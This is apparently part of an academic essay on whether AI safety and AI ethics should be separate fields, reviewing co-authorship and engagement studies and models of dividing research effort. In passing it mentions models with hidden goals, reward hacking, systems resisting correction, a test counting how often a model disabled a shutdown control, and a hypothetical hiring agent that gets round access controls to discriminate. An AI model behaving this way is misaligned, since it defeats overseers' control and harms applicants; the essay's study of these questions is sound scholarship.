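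Llorca Albareda and Rueda (2023), in *Divide and Rule?*, agree with Sætra and Danaher that the subfields work badly, but disagree that most are unnecessary. Poor communication between subfields might call for better links. The subfields that Sætra and Danaher examined mostly concern computing, where overlap is likely, while neuroethics and the ethics of genetics have clearer boundaries. Llorca Albareda and Rueda add that general principles cannot settle everything, because each kind of technology affects people differently, and that no discipline has had perfectly distinct borders.

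A field doesn't need perfectly clear borders, since few sciences have them. Repeated work is a more serious concern, and it affects AI safety too, even though much of AI safety is engineering rather than ethics.

This exchange suggests that a separate field is justified when important questions require training, tools or standards of evidence that existing fields lack, and when the benefit of separation outweighs the duplicated work and lost contact. A difference in the timing or size of a potential harm is not enough unless it also changes what researchers need to know.

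Testing a model for hidden goals and testing a hiring tool for discrimination both meet the first half of this criterion. The first takes technical skills that most ethicists lack, and the second takes knowledge of employment and discrimination that most safety researchers lack. The flattering chatbot is a weaker case for separation, because if one group measured its behaviour as reward hacking and another measured it as manipulation, they could easily repeat each other's work. Much of the expertise needed to study the concentration of power already exists in older disciplines.

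The broader moral questions can also be studied together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* covers privacy, bias, employment, machine ethics and superintelligence in a single entry. The case for separation is therefore strongest for particular kinds of expertise, which don't require a separate field with its own funders and regulators. Specialists can train separately and read different journals while working in the same institutions, as cardiologists and oncologists do in hospitals.

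## How separate the two fields are in practice

AI safety and AI ethics could be in constant contact even if they need different expertise. Researchers have measured this contact by counting who writes papers together, scoring papers for how they treat the other field, and asking people in both fields about their work. The results all point to some separation, but several of the most striking figures exaggerate it.

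### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Most of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general, and three specialise in AI ethics or in secure and trustworthy AI. They listed 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "shutdown problem", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "informed consent". They kept the papers that matched at least one keyword, then had a language model remove those whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

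The keywords also determined each paper's label. Papers that matched only safety keywords counted as safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as ethics, and those that matched both as mixed. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed papers (9.5% of the total). Authors were labeled the same way, based on all their papers taken together.

Counting keywords is a crude way to separate the two fields. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", which appear in papers of every kind, and it has "AI transparency" where the ethics list has just "transparency". In a trial on 225 papers, the keywords caught 90.7% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41.3% and 56%, so Roytburg and Miller added the language model. Two people who checked about 120 of the model's decisions mostly agreed with it, but they were checking whether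 a paper belonged in the collection, not whether the keywords had labelled it correctly. The safety category is also much wider than research on catastrophic risk. The language model's instructions included, as an example of a safety paper, a method for making chatbots produce less harmful content.

The best-known result is that, among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same field (a measure called homophily). If authors had chosen their co-authors without regard to field, the share would have been roughly half, so they seem to have strongly preferred co-authors in their own field.

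However, 51.0% of those 4,564 regular authors were mixed, while 27.0% had published purely on safety and 22.0% purely on ethics. The mixed majority suggests that the fields are not two closed camps, although the loose keywords probably put some authors in the mixed group by accident. One stray match in ten papers is enough to make an author mixed.

It therefore matters whether the 83.1% counts links to mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' links and 68.2% of ethics authors' links were within their own field. For every 100 links between the fields, these percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, are within a field. The three figures are consistent only if the total excludes links to anyone classed as mixed.

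Leaving out the mixed authors cannot fully explain Roytburg and Miller's homophily figure. A paper's keywords count for everyone who wrote it, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never be linked. Without the mixed authors, every link would therefore fall within one field and homophily would be 100%. Perhaps they assigned each mixed author to the field that author leaned towards, although they mention no such step in describing their method. They put their code and data online with the version published in July 2026, so somebody could check.

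Whatever the rule for classifying authors was, the figure can't support the claim that more than four in five collaborations are between people "exclusively focused" on one field. If it came from assigning authors who had worked in both fields to just one, many of the collaborations counted as staying within a field include those authors.

Labelling authors by their papers also raises homophily, because co-authors share papers. A single paper on reward hacking moves all of its authors towards the safety label, and for someone with only two papers, it is half the evidence. Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with versions in which they had shuffled the labels among authors at random, and found significantly higher homophily in the real one. But shuffling also breaks the link between a shared paper and its authors' labels, so the test cannot separate a preference for one's own field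 from this effect of the labelling.

Only 9.5% of the papers used keywords from both lists, even though the lists overlap and contain some very common words. This simpler number may be better evidence of separation because it does not depend on how anyone classified the authors.

Co-authorship is a narrow measure of contact. Roytburg and Miller chose it over citations because a citation can mean many things, whereas people who write a paper together have to engage with each other's work. But two fields could constantly borrow ideas from each other without writing joint papers, and they would still look separate by this measure. For example, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cited research on fairness in hiring, and that citation created no link in a co-authorship network.

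### How fragile the links are

A chain of co-authors can connect two people who have never worked together. Roytburg and Miller calculated how many pairs of authors were connected this way within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

They emphasise the middle row, which shows that 16.9% of pairs of one ethics author and one safety author were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the field labels. Yet pairs of two ethics authors were less likely to be that close than these cross-field pairs.

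The 21.5% is also a doubtful baseline, because even pairs within the same field averaged only 19.3%. The gap between the fields therefore cannot explain the whole shortfall. Same-field pairs likely fall below the baseline because shuffling assigns many of the safety and ethics labels to mixed authors, who probably have more papers and co-authors. Measured against 19.3%, the cross-field figure is 2.4 percentage points lower. By seven steps, the difference is 1.0 point and no longer statistically significant.

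Roytburg and Miller make a stronger claim about fragility. They looked at the shortest chains between safety authors and ethics authors, and found that the 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, carried 58.0% of them. The top 5% carried 88.1%. They concluded that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people. (The abstract of the published version attributes these connections to 5% of papers, but the results count authors.)

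They tested this against two kinds of random network. In one they shuffled the labels but kept the links. In the other they rewired the links at random but kept each author's number of co-authors.

| Share of cross-field shortest paths | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing the 100 best-connected authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |

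When the "safety" and "ethics" labels are shuffled at random, 52.9% of the paths between the two groups still run through the top 1% of researchers, so a few prolific people connect the network however it is divided. With the real labels, the share is 5.1 points higher for the top 1% and 1.7 points higher for the top 5%. Both differences are statistically significant but small. The rewired network differs much more from the real one, which shows that co-authorship in AI is more concentrated than chance would make it but is little evidence about safety and ethics in particular.

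Removing the 100 best-connected authors cut the top 1%'s share of the paths from 58.0% to zero, the most dramatic result, which Roytburg and Miller took as a sign of extreme fragility. But the same drop to zero occurred in both random networks, so it does not distinguish the real network from a random one. It probably occurred because removing 100 people removes all 46 in the top 1%.

A modest version of the claim has better support. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised homophily from 83.1% to 90.7%, which suggests that those authors did more than others to connect the fields. But 400 people are nearly 9% of the network, which is more than a handful.

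### How papers treat the other field

Researchers who never write together can still respond to each other's arguments in print. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for such responses in 3,555 papers published up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of AIES and FAccT. AI safety has no such conference, so they collected 1,780 papers from an earlier review and from the publications of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints.

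The researchers distinguish four modes of engagement, or ways one field can deal with its disagreements with the other. In the latest version of the study, they used GPT-6 Luna, a language model, to score each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and on integration. The engagement score runs from never mentioning the other field to making the relationship between the fields the paper's main topic. The integration score runs from working entirely within one field's way of thinking, or treating the other field only as an opponent, to building a method or proposal that serves both. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high. The researchers left out 19 papers whose full text was not available online.

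| Mode | Definition | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Trying to discredit the other side | High | Low | 32 |
| Disengagement | Refusing to engage with the substance of the disagreement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Pursuing separate agendas side by side, with only a verbal nod to the other field | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Setting out the disagreements while looking for common ground and chances to collaborate | High | High | 59 |

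Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers, but the name is misleading. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal, whereas the scores measure only how little a paper discusses the other field. A paper on training a classifier with mislabelled images would score 1 on both scales even though its authors had not refused to engage with the other field. Most papers in any field are about their own problem rather than relations with other fields, so it is hard to know whether 95.4% is high without the same figure for another pair of related fields.

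The "radical confrontation" category has a similar problem, because a careful argument against the other field's priorities can score high on engagement and low on integration without trying to discredit anyone. One paper in this group argues that worries about losing control of AI assume that deployed systems work, when they often do not. This is an ordinary scholarly objection, though people in AI safety may think it is wrong.

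About 40% of safety papers mentioned AI ethics, while 25% of ethics papers mentioned AI safety. Ethics papers made up 26 of the 32 cases of confrontation. Safety papers made up two thirds of the cases of coexistence and 38 of the 59 cases of bridging. But among papers that mentioned the other field, bridging was about equally common, at 4.8% for ethics papers and 5.4% for safety papers. Safety researchers seem to bridge more often mainly because they mention ethics more often.

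Ethics researchers may only appear more hostile because of the kinds of writing in the collection. FAccT and AIES publish essays and social criticism, in which it is normal to argue against another group's assumptions. Much of the safety collection consists of technical papers, which leave little room for such arguments. Safety researchers who think poorly of AI ethics may say so on forums or social media, which the collection did not include.

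The scores are not very reliable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand: all 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rare modes, and 100 of the disengaged ones. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed, and changed their own scores when the reasons persuaded them. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62. These changes may well have corrected real mistakes, but the higher figures no longer measure agreement between independent judges.

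Classification errors affect the small groups most. If the model had misclassified just 1% of the disengaged papers, that would be about 34 papers, more than the total classed as radical confrontation. The safest conclusion is that papers dealing seriously with the other field are rare, probably a few in a hundred. The exact split among the three rare modes is much less certain.

Contact between the two fields is most common over whose values an AI system should follow, and almost absent in engineering. About 31% of the bridging papers dealt with normative and moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. None of the bridging papers dealt with making systems robust against attack, a topic of 20% of the disengaged papers.

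Papers that ignore the other field may still study its problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed the risks and remedies that each field studies, and one of them assigned papers to categories from both lists. Among disengaged papers, 17% of the categories assigned to ethics papers came from the safety list, and 28% of those assigned to safety papers came from the ethics list. Nobody checked these assignments independently. If they are roughly right, the two fields do a good deal of work on shared topics without mentioning each other, which is part of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's case for the fields working together.

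### What counts as AI safety

How wide the gap looks depends on which papers count as AI safety. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed the topics of the peer-reviewed literature. They searched two large databases on 1 November 2023 for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed up the references of 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates, including only papers whose authors gave the need for safe AI as a reason for the work.

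They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data. The next largest were, in order, lack of monitoring, misspecified systems, lack of control enforcement, unsafe exploration, adversarial attacks and data that change over time. The smallest group, undesirable behaviour, covered systems that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards, and included the papers that directly discuss existential risk.

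Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues a long tradition of engineering safety, like that of aviation or medicine. They worry that equating AI safety with existential risk shuts out researchers who work on it for other reasons, and may turn people who doubt the existential risk against safety measures in general.

Their search method partly explains this result. Searching for "robust" brings in many ordinary machine learning papers, including work on noisy data by people who may not consider themselves part of an AI safety community. The review also left out most preprints and everything on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where many safety researchers discuss their work. One would expect these sources to contain the most about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these gaps, and also that the field has kept changing since their search. The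 review is good evidence that much peer-reviewed research presented as AI safety has no special connection with existential risk, but poor evidence of what share of all AI safety research does.

This affects the other two studies as well. The collection that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored for engagement grew out of this review, so it contains many engineering papers that had no reason to discuss AI ethics. About 12% of the disengaged papers dealt with noise and outliers. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, forums and company reports. Leaving out company reports could overstate the separation, because a report that tested one model for both bias and loss of control would add nothing to their network. Leaving out forums could instead understate it, if the safety researchers who publish only there have the least contact with ethics.

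### What researchers say about working together

Bo and colleagues asked researchers why they do or do not collaborate, which paper counts cannot show. They used the survey of 93 researchers and longer interviews with 17. Of those surveyed, 32 were mainly technical, 26 worked on people and society, 25 on governance and 10 on philosophy or ethical theory. These disciplines do not match the two fields, and they overlap, since 77 of the 93 named a second area of work.

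The survey asked about four risks: programmers losing their skills, smaller languages declining, human extinction caused by misaligned AI, and biased decisions in courts, hospitals and hiring. Respondents' ratings of how serious these risks are did not differ significantly by discipline, although governance researchers thought the risks more imminent. This is a little surprising if the fields are divided by their views on extinction. But the survey had only 93 respondents, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence of agreement, and a rating that combines likelihood and severity can hide disagreement about each.

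The disciplines differed more over methods. Bo and colleagues asked how useful various studies, with and without human participants, would be for understanding each risk. Technical researchers, who also collaborated least across disciplines, favoured studies with people less strongly than social researchers did. Some of their reasons were good. Interviewees described existing experiments with users as badly controlled, and pointed out that companies update their models too often to test every version on people. Other reasons, such as unfamiliarity with interviews as a method, had more to do with habit.

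Cost is another obstacle. One interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000, while another had abandoned a human-AI interaction study that would have cost about $300,000. In the survey, lack of time was the most serious obstacle to research with people, followed by lack of money. Supervisors matter too. One doctoral student, whose adviser cared mainly about benchmark scores, described fitting social questions into a thesis that still looked like ordinary AI research.

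The two fields can be this separate without being hostile to each other. A philosopher in the study thought the two communities used different methods but had the same way of thinking, and had trouble finding the right people to talk to. But a governance researcher felt that safety groups had the money and the presence at the annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and a social researcher thought that attempts there to bring the two communities together had not quite worked.

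The study recruited mainly through that conference, so people who avoid such events were unlikely to take part, and the interviewees in particular were probably already sympathetic to research with people. The survey may well understate how separate the fields are. Only seven participants worked in industry, so it also provides very little evidence about collaboration inside AI companies.

### Separation and harm

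None of these studies measured whether separation makes research worse. Two groups that need different training may do good work without writing papers together, and a joint paper can waste their time. A low rate of collaboration is a problem only if it causes failures, such as repeated work or a danger that each group leaves to the other.

Roytburg and Miller think the separation between the fields causes problems in policy. They write that international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias and fairness, while UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI does not deal with long-term catastrophic risks. Even if both descriptions are fair, the separation of researchers may not be the cause. Governments decide what such documents should cover, and may want one on catastrophic risk and another on rights. A co-authorship network cannot show which explanation is right.

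Bo and colleagues offer a more convincing example of harm, drawn from research on explainable AI, which aims to show people why a system reached its decision. Researchers built technical methods on the assumption that explanations would help people work with AI. Others tested this on users and found that explanations could make people rely on the system too much and make worse decisions. Earlier contact might have saved some of that effort. But the gap here was between people who build tools and people who study users, and it could just as easily occur within either field.

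## The argument from the division of labour

The separation between AI safety and AI ethics could be an advantage. Scientists specialise in almost every subject, and two fields that each do their own work well may prevent more harm than one field that tries to do everything. Step by step, the case for separate fields runs like this:

1. The two fields work on different problems.
2. Specialists solve such problems better than generalists do.
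3. Different methods need different standards of review.
4. Forcing the fields into a single way of thinking would dilute both.
5. So research as a whole gains if each field has its own organisation.

Much of this is plausible. The two fields need different skills, and a reviewer trained in only one could easily approve bad work in the other. The worry about dilution, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also raise, has some merit too, because young researchers tend to copy the methods that get people hired. If most reviewers in a merged field were engineers, students might stop interviewing rejected job applicants, even if those interviews revealed a lot about discrimination.

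But the conclusion does not follow from the other steps. Specialists can work in one organisation, and someone who objects to forcing two fields together can still accept voluntary links between them. The argument also assumes that researchers will divide themselves sensibly among the problems, that neither field needs the other's answers to do its work, and that no important problem falls between them. Philosophers of science have built mathematical models of how researchers should divide themselves among problems, and these give the argument its most rigorous support.

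### Two methods for one problem

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked when a community of scientists should keep working on an idea that most of them think is probably wrong. He imagined that in 1787 one experiment shifted the evidence slightly, from 51% in favour of the old phlogiston theory of burning to 51% in favour of Lavoisier's new chemistry. If every chemist followed the evidence, they would all switch at once, and nobody would keep working on the old theory. With the evidence so close, the community would do better with some chemists working on each theory. In a real case from geology in the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that no force could move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory of continental drift, which turned out to be right.

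Kitcher made the point more precise with a story about chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can photograph it with X-rays, or guess at the structure and build models. Everyone agrees that a single chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use X-rays and never find the answer. Each chemist should have asked where one more person would help most, rather than which method is better.

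Kitcher's return function gives a method's chance of success for each number of people using it. The chance rises as people join, up to a ceiling. If each extra person adds less than the one before, it is often best to divide the chemists between the two methods, especially when there are many chemists, when the chance of success rises quickly with effort, or when the two ceilings are close together.

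Suppose there are six chemists. If n of them use X-rays, that method has a 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) chance of success. If n of them build models, that method has a 0.4 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) chance. One person therefore achieves half of a method's ceiling, two achieve three quarters, and so on. With all six on X-rays, the chance of finding the structure is 0.59, but the last two chemists contribute only 0.03 of this. If those two build models instead, X-rays still have a 0.56 chance and model-building has a 0.30 chance. Assuming the methods succeed or fail independently, both fail with a probability of 0.44 × 0.70, or 0.31, so the chance of success rises to 0.69. (Kitcher assumed for simplicity that the two methods could not both succeed, which would make three and three the best split here.)

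Selfish chemists would divide themselves in the same way. Kitcher also imagined "ruthless egoists" who care only about winning a prize. The prize goes to someone using the successful method, and everyone using that method has an equal chance of winning. When all six use X-rays, each has about a 0.10 chance of the prize, while the first to switch to models would have a 0.20 chance. A second chemist would also gain by switching, but a third would not, so the egoists settle on the four-and-two split. Selfishness works less well if a method makes little progress until enough people work on it. Nobody then gains by switching alone, and the head of a laboratory may have to move a whole group at once.

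A chemist in Kitcher's model can't tell that too many others are using X-rays without knowing what they are doing and how well it is going. The model is therefore a reason both to pursue different approaches and to stay informed about other people's.

### Two problems and two goals

The chemists all want the same result, and either method could produce it. Kitcher's general description of the problem allows scientists to have different goals, but he then assumes a single goal to make the problem easier to investigate. AI safety and AI ethics share a goal only in the loose sense that both aim to prevent harm. A reliable test for hidden goals in AI systems would not help job applicants who face discrimination, so success in one field can't replace success in the other.

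Suppose, using the same numbers, that six researchers can each work on a test for hidden goals or a test for hiring bias. If n researchers work on a test, its chance of success is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) for hidden goals and 0.4 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) for hiring bias. The sensible aim is now to maximise the total expected value, found by multiplying each test's chance of success by its value and adding the results, rather than the chance that at least one test succeeds.

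| Split of six people | One problem, two methods: chance of success | Hidden goals and hiring bias, equal value: total | Hidden goals worth 100 times as much: total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 0 | 0.591 | 0.591 | **59.1** |
| 5 and 1 | 0.665 | 0.781 | 58.3 |
| 4 and 2 | **0.694** | 0.863 | 56.6 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.691 | **0.875** | 52.9 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.656 | 0.825 | 45.4 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.571 | 0.688 | 30.4 |
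| 0 and 6 | 0.394 | 0.394 | 0.4 |

If the two tests are equally valuable, three people should work on each. If one is worth a hundred times as much as the other, all six should work on that one. Two people could agree about every chance of success and still disagree about whether the more valuable test is the one for hidden goals or the one for hiring bias. They would then assign all six people to different tests, and Kitcher's model gives neither of them a reason to change their mind.

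Smaller disagreements about the tests' relative value matter less. Four of the six people should work on the test for hidden goals if it is worth between 1.3 and 5.3 times as much as the other test, so two people who think it is worth twice as much and five times as much would choose the same split. All six should work on it only if it is worth more than about 21 times as much.

A larger workforce also favours a split. With twenty researchers and a hundredfold difference in value, fourteen should work on hidden goals and six on hiring bias, because a fifteenth person would add almost nothing to the work on hidden goals. However, this depends on how quickly returns diminish. If each extra person closed only a tenth, rather than half, of the remaining gap to the ceiling, all twenty should work on hidden goals. Nobody knows the real return functions for either field, so two people with the same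 values could reasonably disagree about how to divide the researchers.

Kitcher's model therefore supports diversity among people who share a goal but cannot settle a dispute over which goal matters more. At the end of the paper, Kitcher himself separates the division of labour within a field from the division among fields, and both from how much a society should spend on knowledge at all. Magnus (2007) argues that accounts like Kitcher's run into problems because they attribute a function to science as a whole. The dispute between AI safety and AI ethics is partly about what that function should be. The example also assumes a fixed number of researchers, but whether the two fields draw on a fixed pool of people and money is an empirical question.

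### Credit as an incentive

Kitcher's prize resembles the way scientists reward each other. Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit, and a rival who was a week behind gets little or nothing. The rule seems harsh, but Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defends it as a way of allocating researchers among projects to benefit society as much as possible. A crowded project offers each newcomer a smaller chance of being first, so ambitious researchers have a reason to choose a less crowded one.

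This defence works best when a second discovery adds little. Once chemists know the structure of a molecule, finding it again is not very useful. But Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, argues that the defence depends on strong assumptions about whether findings would hold up if others repeated the work. Research on AI often needs repeating. For example, somebody should repeat Gao and colleagues' hiring audit with more models from 2023, since its claim of a reversal rests on only one such model. Whoever does so will probably get less credit than the original team, even if the result overturns the claim.

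Researchers also earn credit only when their peers value their results. If safety researchers reward discoveries about hidden goals and ethics researchers reward discoveries about discrimination, both groups may treat a result that matters to both fields as a side issue. Separate systems of credit could therefore spread researchers well across the problems within each field but discourage them from working on problems the fields share. A prize or hiring committee with members from both fields could weaken this effect without a merger.

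### Mavericks and followers

Kitcher's chemists know how promising each method is before they start. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated researchers who have to find out as they go. Each square on their 101-by-101 map stands for one approach to a topic, meaning a particular combination of question, instruments, methods and background theory. The square's height represents the importance of what that approach would reveal. Most of the map is flat, but it has two hills.

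Weisberg and Muldoon placed three kinds of researcher on the map. Controls ignore everyone else and climb whenever they find higher ground. Followers prefer squares that others have already visited. Mavericks look at where others have been and go somewhere new.

Ten mavericks found both summits in 99% of the simulations, after an average of 80 rounds. Ten controls did so in 95% of them, but typically needed more than 2,500 rounds. Ten followers never found both. Four hundred mavericks explored 90% of the important squares, while four hundred followers explored only 17%, because they often went in circles on each other's trails. Adding ten mavericks to the followers raised the share explored to 28%, partly because the mavericks opened up new ground for the followers.

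In Weisberg and Muldoon's simulation, groups made up entirely of mavericks did best at finding the important approaches. Weisberg and Muldoon still concluded that the best community would probably have a few mavericks and many followers, but this rests on their assumption that being a maverick is more demanding, which the simulation did not model. They also warned against drawing quantitative conclusions from such an idealised model. In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) identified errors behind the original conclusions and argued that seeking out novel approaches need not be the best strategy.

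Even if the results held, they would be a poor argument for cutting links between fields. Mavericks do well because they can see where others have been, which in real science means reading other people's papers. Without this, they would waste time on ground that others had already covered. The map also represents a single topic, about as broad as a specialised conference. Everyone on it agrees which discoveries are important, whereas safety and ethics researchers often disagree about this.

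### When less communication helps

In some models, contact itself can be harmful. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, found that a scientific community can be more reliable when its members know less about each other's results, although it then takes longer to reach a conclusion.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor 2017) explains the model with a story about doctors. An old drug works in 50% of cases and a new one in 50.1%, but the doctors don't know that the new one is better. Each doctor prescribes the drug she thinks is better, then updates her opinion using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with. If the first patients on the new drug happen to do badly and every doctor hears about it, all the doctors may go back to the old drug, and nobody will collect the evidence that would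 correct the mistake. If each doctor hears from only two colleagues, the misleading results spread more slowly, and someone is more likely to keep prescribing the new drug long enough to show that it works better.

The history of stomach ulcers looks like a real case of too much contact leading scientists astray. In the mid-twentieth century, doctors largely abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and only decades later did researchers discover the main cause, *Helicobacter pylori*. On the usual account, a single large study by a gastroenterologist named Palmer had convinced almost everyone that bacteria could not live in the stomach. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) re-examines whether Palmer's study was the main reason doctors abandoned the idea. Even if it was, one case can't show how often such contact misleads scientists.

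Rosenstock and colleagues ran the model with many more settings and found that limited contact improves accuracy only when the problem is hard, meaning that the two options are almost equally good, the community is small, and each batch of evidence is small. With ten doctors who each treat a thousand patients per round, the benefit disappeared once the new drug worked 52.5% of the time. With a hundred doctors and the original 50.1%, full contact led to the right answer in 99.12% of simulations and limited contact in 100%. But the doctors with limited contact needed an average of 1,977 rounds to reach it, compared with 20 for those with full contact.

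AI safety may meet some of these conditions because evidence about catastrophic risks is scarce, but that scarcity is also a strong reason to share the evidence there is. Rosenstock and colleagues point out better ways to avoid settling on a wrong answer too early. Some researchers can stubbornly keep testing the less popular option, or the community can demand more evidence before it accepts a conclusion. Both let everyone see all the data. Rosenstock and colleagues also describe work by Holman and Bruner, who found that well-connected communities do better when some members are only trying to win others over to their view. Such members are a realistic worry in AI safety, where companies study the safety of their own products.

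Zollman's later work makes permanent separation harder to defend. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), he argues that diversity should last long enough to stop people from abandoning good theories too soon, but not so long that they never agree. Limited information and strong initial beliefs can each preserve diversity, but together they make it last too long, and the community does worse than with either alone.

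This combination may describe the dispute over whether AI could escape human control. Many people in AI safety and AI ethics hold firm and opposite views on it, and few of their papers engage with the other field. More contact would not necessarily resolve the disagreement, since *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus* (Zollman, 2012) found that contact only sometimes helps a group reach agreement and truth. On questions that only one of the fields studies, such as how a particular hiring tool treats older applicants, these models give no reason to restrict or increase contact.

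### Whether safety can be separated from ethics

A good distribution of researchers between the two fields would still be of little use if neither field could finish its work without the other. Supporters of separation can reply that a system's safety and its moral quality are different properties. Baum's imaginary program for attacking infrastructure was safe but unethical. A system that followed a respected moral theory exactly could be very dangerous, for example if it calculated that secretly infecting a hundred patients would lead to a cure for thousands. Because each property can exist without the other, it seems that different people could study them.

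Programmers use a similar principle called separation of concerns. They divide a program into parts so that someone can change one part without understanding all the others. In AI, engineers would work out how to make a system reliably follow whatever values people give it, and other people would decide what those values should be. Engineers could then start work without waiting for philosophers to settle moral questions they have disagreed about for more than two thousand years. If engineers could build a system that accepted correction, people could also change its values later.

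However, two properties can be different and still be impossible to work on separately, like the weight and strength of a bridge. Safety and ethics are connected in a similar way, because a useful definition of safety cannot rule out all harm. A hiring tool that recommends one applicant disappoints the others, and a medical system may have to recommend a painful treatment. Safety researchers therefore need to know which harms are undue, which is a moral question.

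Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Almost anything an agent does has some tiny chance of causing serious harm, so a rule against all such risks would leave it almost unable to act. A rule that allowed risks below one in a million would be more practical, but engineering alone can't decide whether that threshold is acceptable, who should benefit, or whether the people in danger should have a say.

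Accepting correction raises moral questions too. Suppose an employer orders its screening agent to delete evidence of discrimination. If the agent obeys, it helps cover up a wrong, but it can protect the applicants only by resisting human control. Before engineers can build an agent that accepts correction, they need to know whose corrections it should accept and whether there are any exceptions.

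This undermines the case for separate fields more when the task is deciding what a system should be allowed to do than when it is measuring what the system does. Almost every moral view treats human extinction as an undue harm, so researchers can look for hidden goals without first agreeing on a theory of fairness. In the shortcut test, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues could count how often a model disabled a shutdown control without consulting a philosopher, but they would need a moral or legal standard to decide when a model ought to disable one.

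The comparison with software may also count against complete separation. Programmers who divide a program between them first agree on what each part will pass to the others. Without that agreement, the program may fail even if each part works perfectly. Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics would need a similar agreement, such as a shared description of which harms a safety test should look for, and they would have to talk to each other to write it.

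### Problems that fall between the fields

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe collaborations in which one side works on fairness, the other works on alignment, and nobody asks how the two interact. They see some advantages in this, since people can form broad coalitions without first resolving deep disagreements. But they warn that both fields can miss important issues that lie where they meet, and that each may reinvent ideas the other already has.

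The agent that screens job applicants shows how this could happen. Suppose the ethics team tests it only with résumés and finds that it treats everyone equally. The safety team finds that it occasionally gets round access controls, and records this as a minor fault. Neither team notices that at those times the agent reads applicants' medical records and rejects people with disabilities. The company then releases an agent that discriminates, even though both teams did competent work on the problem they were responsible for.

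The diminishing returns that justify dividing labour are also a reason to assign people to such gaps. In the earlier example, three researchers work on hidden goals and three on hiring bias, and both tests are equally valuable. Suppose there is a third problem, the interaction between the two, with the same value and return function as hiring bias. The first person to work on it would add 0.20 to the total. Moving that person from hidden goals would reduce that project's contribution by 0.075, and moving them from hiring bias would reduce its contribution by 0.05. The best arrangement is two people on each problem, which raises the total from 0.875 to 1.05.

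This calculation assumes that a lone researcher can make progress. Interaction problems may need a critical mass of researchers, since few people understand both access controls and employment discrimination. If so, a single volunteer would achieve little, and a funder or the head of a laboratory would have to move several people at once, as in Kitcher's story.

It is unclear who would test the whole system. Individual researchers have little incentive to do so, because work on the border between fields earns little credit. The company that builds the agent is best placed to run the test, but it may prefer not to find a problem that would delay the release. A regulator could require a combined test if it knew enough to ask for one. Each of these bodies could act while the two fields kept their own journals and conferences.

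A merger would also leave some gaps. Reviewers in a merged field would have their own favourite topics, and people working on anything else would have one fewer community to turn to. The merged field would still lack the economists and lawyers whose knowledge is needed to study the concentration of power.

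## Whether one field takes attention and money from the other

The calculations about dividing labour assumed a fixed number of researchers. If AI safety and AI ethics also share a fixed supply of money and attention, growth in one must shrink the other, an effect economists call crowding out. Many people in AI ethics believe this is already happening to their field.

### The distraction argument

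The usual name for their complaint is the distraction argument. It has four premises:

1. The attention and money available for AI's harms come from a fixed pool.
2. Concern about speculative risks, such as human extinction, draws on that pool.
3. The loss falls on people whom AI systems harm now.
4. The speculative risks do not justify this loss.

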